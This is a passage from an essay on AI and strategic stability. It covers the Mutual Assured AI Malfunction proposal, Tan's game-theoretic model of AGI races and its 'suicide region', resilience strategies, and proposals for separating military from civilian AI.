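The best argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that governments will think about sabotage if they come to believe that superintelligence decides everything, whether or not anyone names the strategy. In Perry World House's article on military AI and deterrence, however, Erica Lonergan treats the MAIM proposal as an example of hype about how AI will affect strategic stability. If the technology matters less than its promoters say, teaching governments to see a rival's data centers as a mortal threat could create the danger that MAIM is supposed to manage.

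Delaney estimates that the mechanism has about a 25 percent chance of working. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that its attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. These figures are guesses, but they show how the mechanism can be unlikely to work even when each step is more likely than not.

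### An AI race without a second strike

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers a formal argument that an AI race has no equivalent of a second strike. Two players compete to deploy AGI. Let π be the chance that it stays under control, V the value of winning, D the damage to each player if control fails, and I the cost of deploying it. In the simplest case, where the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

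- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term, D, appears in both lines because a runaway AI would harm the loser as much as the winner. It cancels out when a player compares the two, so deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however terrible the disaster. For a nuclear first strike, Tan compares attacking with staying at peace, where the attacker suffers nothing. Attacking is then better only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is Brodie's inequality with the cost of the attack added. This threshold rises with D, so a worse disaster is a stronger deterrent.

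Suppose π is 0.8, D is 1,000 and I is 10. A nuclear attack is then rational only for a prize above 262.5, but deploying in the AI race is rational for any prize above 12.5. With a prize of 100, deploying first is worth −130 and coming second is worth −200, so each player deploys. Both would be better off if neither deployed, since each would get zero. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 262.5 the "suicide region." If D rises to 10,000, the top of the range rises to about 2,500 and the bottom stays at 12.5.

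Tan also finds that concern about safety can make the race worse. A player who thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of staying under control and its rival's has a 70 percent chance sees an extra benefit of 100, a tenth of D, in going first. The player's incentive to go first grows with its fear of a disaster.

The result depends on the strong assumption that a player who waits will certainly see its rival deploy. Suppose instead that the rival would deploy with probability *p*, and that nothing happens if both wait. With a prize of 100, deploying is better only if *p* is above 65 percent. If D is 10,000, *p* must be above 96.5 percent. The size of the disaster therefore matters again, and the situation resembles the Stag Hunt.

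Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon earlier found that two states can settle into mutual restraint if the harm from losing control would outweigh the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes states that have not yet begun to race, whereas the United States and China already have. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this and stress that each country's behavior influences whether the other races. Tan's model is therefore better at explaining why a race is hard to stop than at showing that one is unavoidable.

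In the model, a state that loses the AI race only misses the prize and shares in any disaster. If it also expected the winner to conquer it, a loss of 500 in the model's payoffs, it would deploy dangerous AI once it saw about a 22 percent chance that its rival was about to, rather than 65 percent. A nuclear force that could still retaliate after its owner lost the race removes the fear of conquest. This supports Fearon's view that if AGI cannot end nuclear vulnerability, there is much less reason to panic about who builds it first. On these numbers, keeping mutual vulnerability makes an AI race less reckless but does not end it.

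Tan suggests two ways to change the incentives. First, a regulator could require a developer to post a large sum that it forfeits if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region completely, the sum would have to be twice the damage of a global catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could pay, but a smaller sum would still help. Second, the winner could share the prize with the loser, who would need about 49 percent of it with the numbers above.

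A promise to share the gains from AGI faces the same objection that Gorbachev raised to sharing missile defenses. The loser would have to believe that the winner would hand over half even after it no longer needed the loser's consent. Tan adds that inspections would calm the race while both sides were far from AGI, but could set off a final sprint once one side saw that the other was close.

### What to protect and what to leave exposed

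Other proposals are based on a different lesson from the Cold War, that safety came from being able to absorb an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against a rival's new AI weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threatening preventive war.

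Resilience is closer to a secure second strike than MAIM is, because it lets a government wait. But it conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects remaining easy to attack. Protecting every data center would reassure a country that feared sabotage but alarm one that feared being dominated.

The nuclear powers could partly avoid this conflict because missiles and cities are separate targets. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let each superpower defend some of its silos while leaving most of its people exposed. The equivalent for AI would be to protect nuclear forces, power grids and the computers that hospitals and banks depend on, and to leave only the largest training projects exposed. MIRI would go further and draw the red line at producing advanced chips or concentrating computing power, well before anyone could train a dangerous system. That line would be much easier to see, but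 drawing it there would mean giving up many of AI's benefits.

In the Perry World House volume, arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that the separation is difficult because military and civilian AI often do the same things on the same equipment, so inspectors could not check one without exposing secrets about the other. This is the situation in Jervis's first two worlds, where observers cannot tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make the difference visible, through special hardware, watermarks or safety rules for military systems. They expect companies to join because governments would pay more for approved products and shut unapproved ones out of their markets. This could work for drones and targeting software, but it would help much less with a general-purpose model that a company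 trains for civilian customers and a government later uses to design weapons, which is the case that MAIM was meant to deter.
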